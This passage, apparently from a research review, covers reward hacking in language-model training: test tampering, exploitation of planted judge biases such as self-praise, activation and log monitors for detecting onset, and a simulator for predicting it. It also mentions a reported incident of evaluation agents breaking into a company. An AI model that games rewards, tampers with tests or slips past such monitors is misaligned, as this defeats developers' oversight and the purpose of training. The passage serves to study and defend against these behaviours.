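z = (s − average score in the group) / (standard deviation of scores in the group),

with the divisor set to at least 0.1. Answers with z at or below zero kept their full reward r. For the others, the researchers tried two penalties of strength α:

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r × (1 − α × σ(z)), where σ is the logistic function from the two-feature example.

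The next table applies these formulas to an answer whose shortcut score is one standard deviation above the group's average. For comparison, an honest failure with a below-average score keeps its reward of 0.5.

| Penalty | Reward if the answer passes the tests | Reward if it compiles but fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Additive, α = 1 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Additive, α = 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
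| Multiplicative, α = 1 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| Multiplicative, α = 2 | −1.62 | −0.23 |

Only the multiplicative penalty at α = 2 makes successful tampering worse than honest failure here. When z is positive, σ(z) is more than one half, so 1 − 2σ(z) is negative and the penalty, which Wu and Tang call a discount, reverses the sign of the reward. This fits their results for Phi-4-mini, where the hack rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2.

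The results for both models at α = 2 were:

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama: hack rate | Llama: problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed while generating answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
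| No access to the tests in training, no penalty | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The researchers measured the hack rate when models had access to the tests and the share of problems solved when they did not. They chose α = 2 from the results for Phi-4-mini, so the Llama result is the fairer test. The hack rate also fell substantially for Llama. The multiplicative penalty had little effect on accuracy in models that never had access to the tests.

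Both penalised models still tampered far more often than models that had never had access. This may be partly because the penalty compares answers within a group. If every answer in a group tampers, those with below-average shortcut scores keep the full reward of 3.5, so training reinforces low-scoring tampering. Using the shortcut score in training also makes it a less trustworthy measurement, as with Xu's penalty on unchanged answers to shuffled videos. The fall in the hack rate is still real, because the researchers measured it from the models' behaviour and not from the shortcut score. Comparing the shortcut scores of the remaining tampering answers with those of tampering answers from unpenalised training would show whether the models had learned to avoid the direction while continuing to tamper.

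### A judge with a planted bias

Programs can't check the answers to many tasks, so developers often use another language model as a judge to score each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The model being trained can then earn reward by appealing to the judge's biases. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* includes a medical conversation environment where part of the reward is for sycophancy. In ordinary training, developers seldom know all of a judge's biases, so they can't easily tell when a model begins to exploit one.

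Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which they know the bias because they planted it. The reward is

J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b,

where J_clean is the score from an ordinary judge, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The model trains on the total, while the researchers record both parts. The clean judge probably has biases of its own, so its score is only a reference for quality.

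In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. On each set, they planted one of four biases at a time. The biases favoured certain words, polite or reassuring phrases, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed structure. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The exceptions were polite or reassuring phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed structure on HealthBench.

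Exploiting the bias made the models worse at the tasks. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a reward that favoured self-praise.

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues tracked two quantities at every step to give each run a reference onset. The reward gap is the average of J_biased minus J_clean over all answers. The shortcut's prevalence is the percentage of high-scoring answers (those with a total reward of at least 0.99) that contain it, according to fixed text-matching rules. They smoothed both quantities over five steps.

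The onset is the first step at which both quantities reach their thresholds. To avoid relying on a single pair of thresholds, the researchers combined three for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with four for the prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common of the 12 resulting steps as the onset and reported the earliest and latest as a range.

Since b is either 0 or 1, the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus. If 18% of answers earn it, for example, the gap is 0.09, which meets only the lowest threshold. Both conditions therefore measure how common the shortcut is, and neither depends on whether J_clean has stopped rising. The rule can identify when a shortcut becomes common, but a model could meet it while its answers were still improving.

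To check whether people can judge the shortcuts consistently, five of the researchers independently rated 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one. They did not know which stage of training each answer came from. Pairs of raters agreed 85% of the time.

| Tasks | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Reassuring phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
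| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures whether the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any onset:

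odds ratio = (odds of the feature in successful answers) / (odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers).

If a feature appears in 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones, the ratio is (0.10/0.90)/(0.17/0.83), or 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature and success are unrelated.

Shortcuts with lower odds ratios generally appeared later. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature accompanies good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers. This is plausible, but there are only six runs, and the two self-praise runs account for much of the pattern. The pattern could also reflect how common each feature was at the start, because GRPO can't reinforce something the model never writes. The odds ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is, since a very rare feature can still have a ratio of 1.

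How fast a shortcut spread after its onset seemed to depend on how easily the model could produce it. In five runs, the share of answers containing the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed structure. When asked directly for each feature, the untrained model produced the fixed structure in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how fast the structure spread.

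### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a language model could tell from the training log when the shortcut began, without being told which bias had been planted. Their detection agent could read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards from any training step, and could write programs to analyse them. It typically compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut, and searched the steps in between for the point where it became common.

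The table compares the agent with two alternatives that used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus. One was Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent. The other was a simpler monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers at 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code | Step-by-step monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
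| HealthBench, reassuring phrases | 68 | 75 | 91 | None found |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 86 | 96 | None found |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed structure | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | None found |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |

The detection agent's dates differed from the reference onset by 20 steps on average. Most of the error came from the fixed structure, which spread so slowly that its reference range covers 142 steps. The agent's date for it was within that range. In two runs, the agent's date was outside the reference range, early by five and six steps. Each analysis cost about five cents.

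The agent was less reliable at identifying the bias. In the run where the reward favoured reassuring phrases, it attributed the hacking to padding with comments about the answer. Developers using that description to fix the reward might have targeted the wrong feature.

All six test runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The two runs in which the model never exploited the bias could be used to test this. The agent also had the complete log, including the late steps where the shortcut was obvious. Early in a real training run, it would have only the steps so far, and finding when the hacking began would probably be harder.

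### Monitoring activations while the model writes

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect hacking before a model finishes its answer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a scoring rule on otherwise harmless tasks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and answers.

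The monitor works in four steps:

1. Record the activations in the model's last four layers at every token.
2. Convert them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
3. Reduce these features to a shorter list, and use logistic regression to estimate the probability that they came from the hacking version.
4. Average the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

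The researchers trained the monitor on the control and hacking versions only. They then tested it on models fine-tuned with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o's judgements of the answers as the reference. They report F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed cases).

For models with some hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If it labelled 80% of a model's answers as hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.89.

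The training labels are also a problem because they record which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text contains hacking. The two versions learned from different datasets, so the monitor could succeed by recognising the style of one dataset. The monitor's average probability generally rose with the share of hacking data in fine-tuning, but this would be expected whether it detected hacking or style. A stronger test would use hacking and honest answers that the same model gave to similar prompts.

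The timing of the signal within an answer varied between models. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the estimated probability started high and then fell in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon, the pattern depended on the share of hacking data. Early detection may therefore be harder in some models than in others. These results describe positions within an answer, so they don't show whether the signal would appear before hacking became common during training.

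### Predicting the onset before training

Deng and colleagues try to predict, before a training run begins, when reward hacking will take over. They argue that developers can't expect to close every loophole in advance, citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that those agents seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how the evaluation scored them.

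Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs cover 33 training set-ups and more than 19 million answers to programming problems. Most runs involve a loophole that lets the model supply its own tests. In the rest, the model can earn full reward with code that works only for the examples in the problem statement. Deng and colleagues define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

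Some of the behaviour counted in this onset may be harmless. In the runs where models could supply tests, the detector counts an answer as a hack if its tests are weaker than the official ones, even if its code is correct. A model that solved a problem and added a few simple tests could therefore count as hacking.

Their simulator, SimHack, doesn't represent the network's weights. For each programming problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated answers from these probabilities, calculates GRPO-style advantages and updates the probabilities for every problem. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

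Δ_next = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b).

Here Δ is how much the log-odds of a behaviour, relative to "something else", have changed since the start of training, and ρ depends on the learning rate. A and b depend on the answers just drawn, including answers to other problems, so a successful hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on the rest.

Suppose that, before training, 9% of a model's answers to a problem are correct, 1% are hacks and 90% are other answers. The log-odds of a hack relative to other answers are ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.5. If training raises these log-odds by 4.5 and leaves the log-odds of a correct answer relative to other answers unchanged, hacks become as common as other answers and make up about 48% of the total.

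The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same set-up, and used it to predict the onset for the larger model in eight other set-ups. Its median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each target set-up. Both methods had zero error for one set-up with a low learning rate, probably because hacking never reached 50% and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that set-up, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the estimates from real runs.

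A simulation could give better estimates than real training because onsets varied a lot between repeated runs. Five real runs give only a rough estimate of the median, while SimHack produced 100 simulated runs for each set-up. SimHack also used less compute. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model.

In the real runs, the hacking rate before training was a poor guide to the onset, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%. Having the model write more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably by giving it more chances to find the loophole. Starting with easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems come later, when few correct answers compete with hacks. Wu and Tang's experiment with limits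 on correct answers supports that explanation.

Finally, Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking, and tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four comparison orders. The comparison orders included the easy-first order and one that put the problems most prone to hacking first, so the delay relative to a random order alone could be different.

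SimHack needs example runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that recognises the hack, so it can help developers postpone a shortcut they already know about, but it can't reveal a loophole that nobody has noticed.
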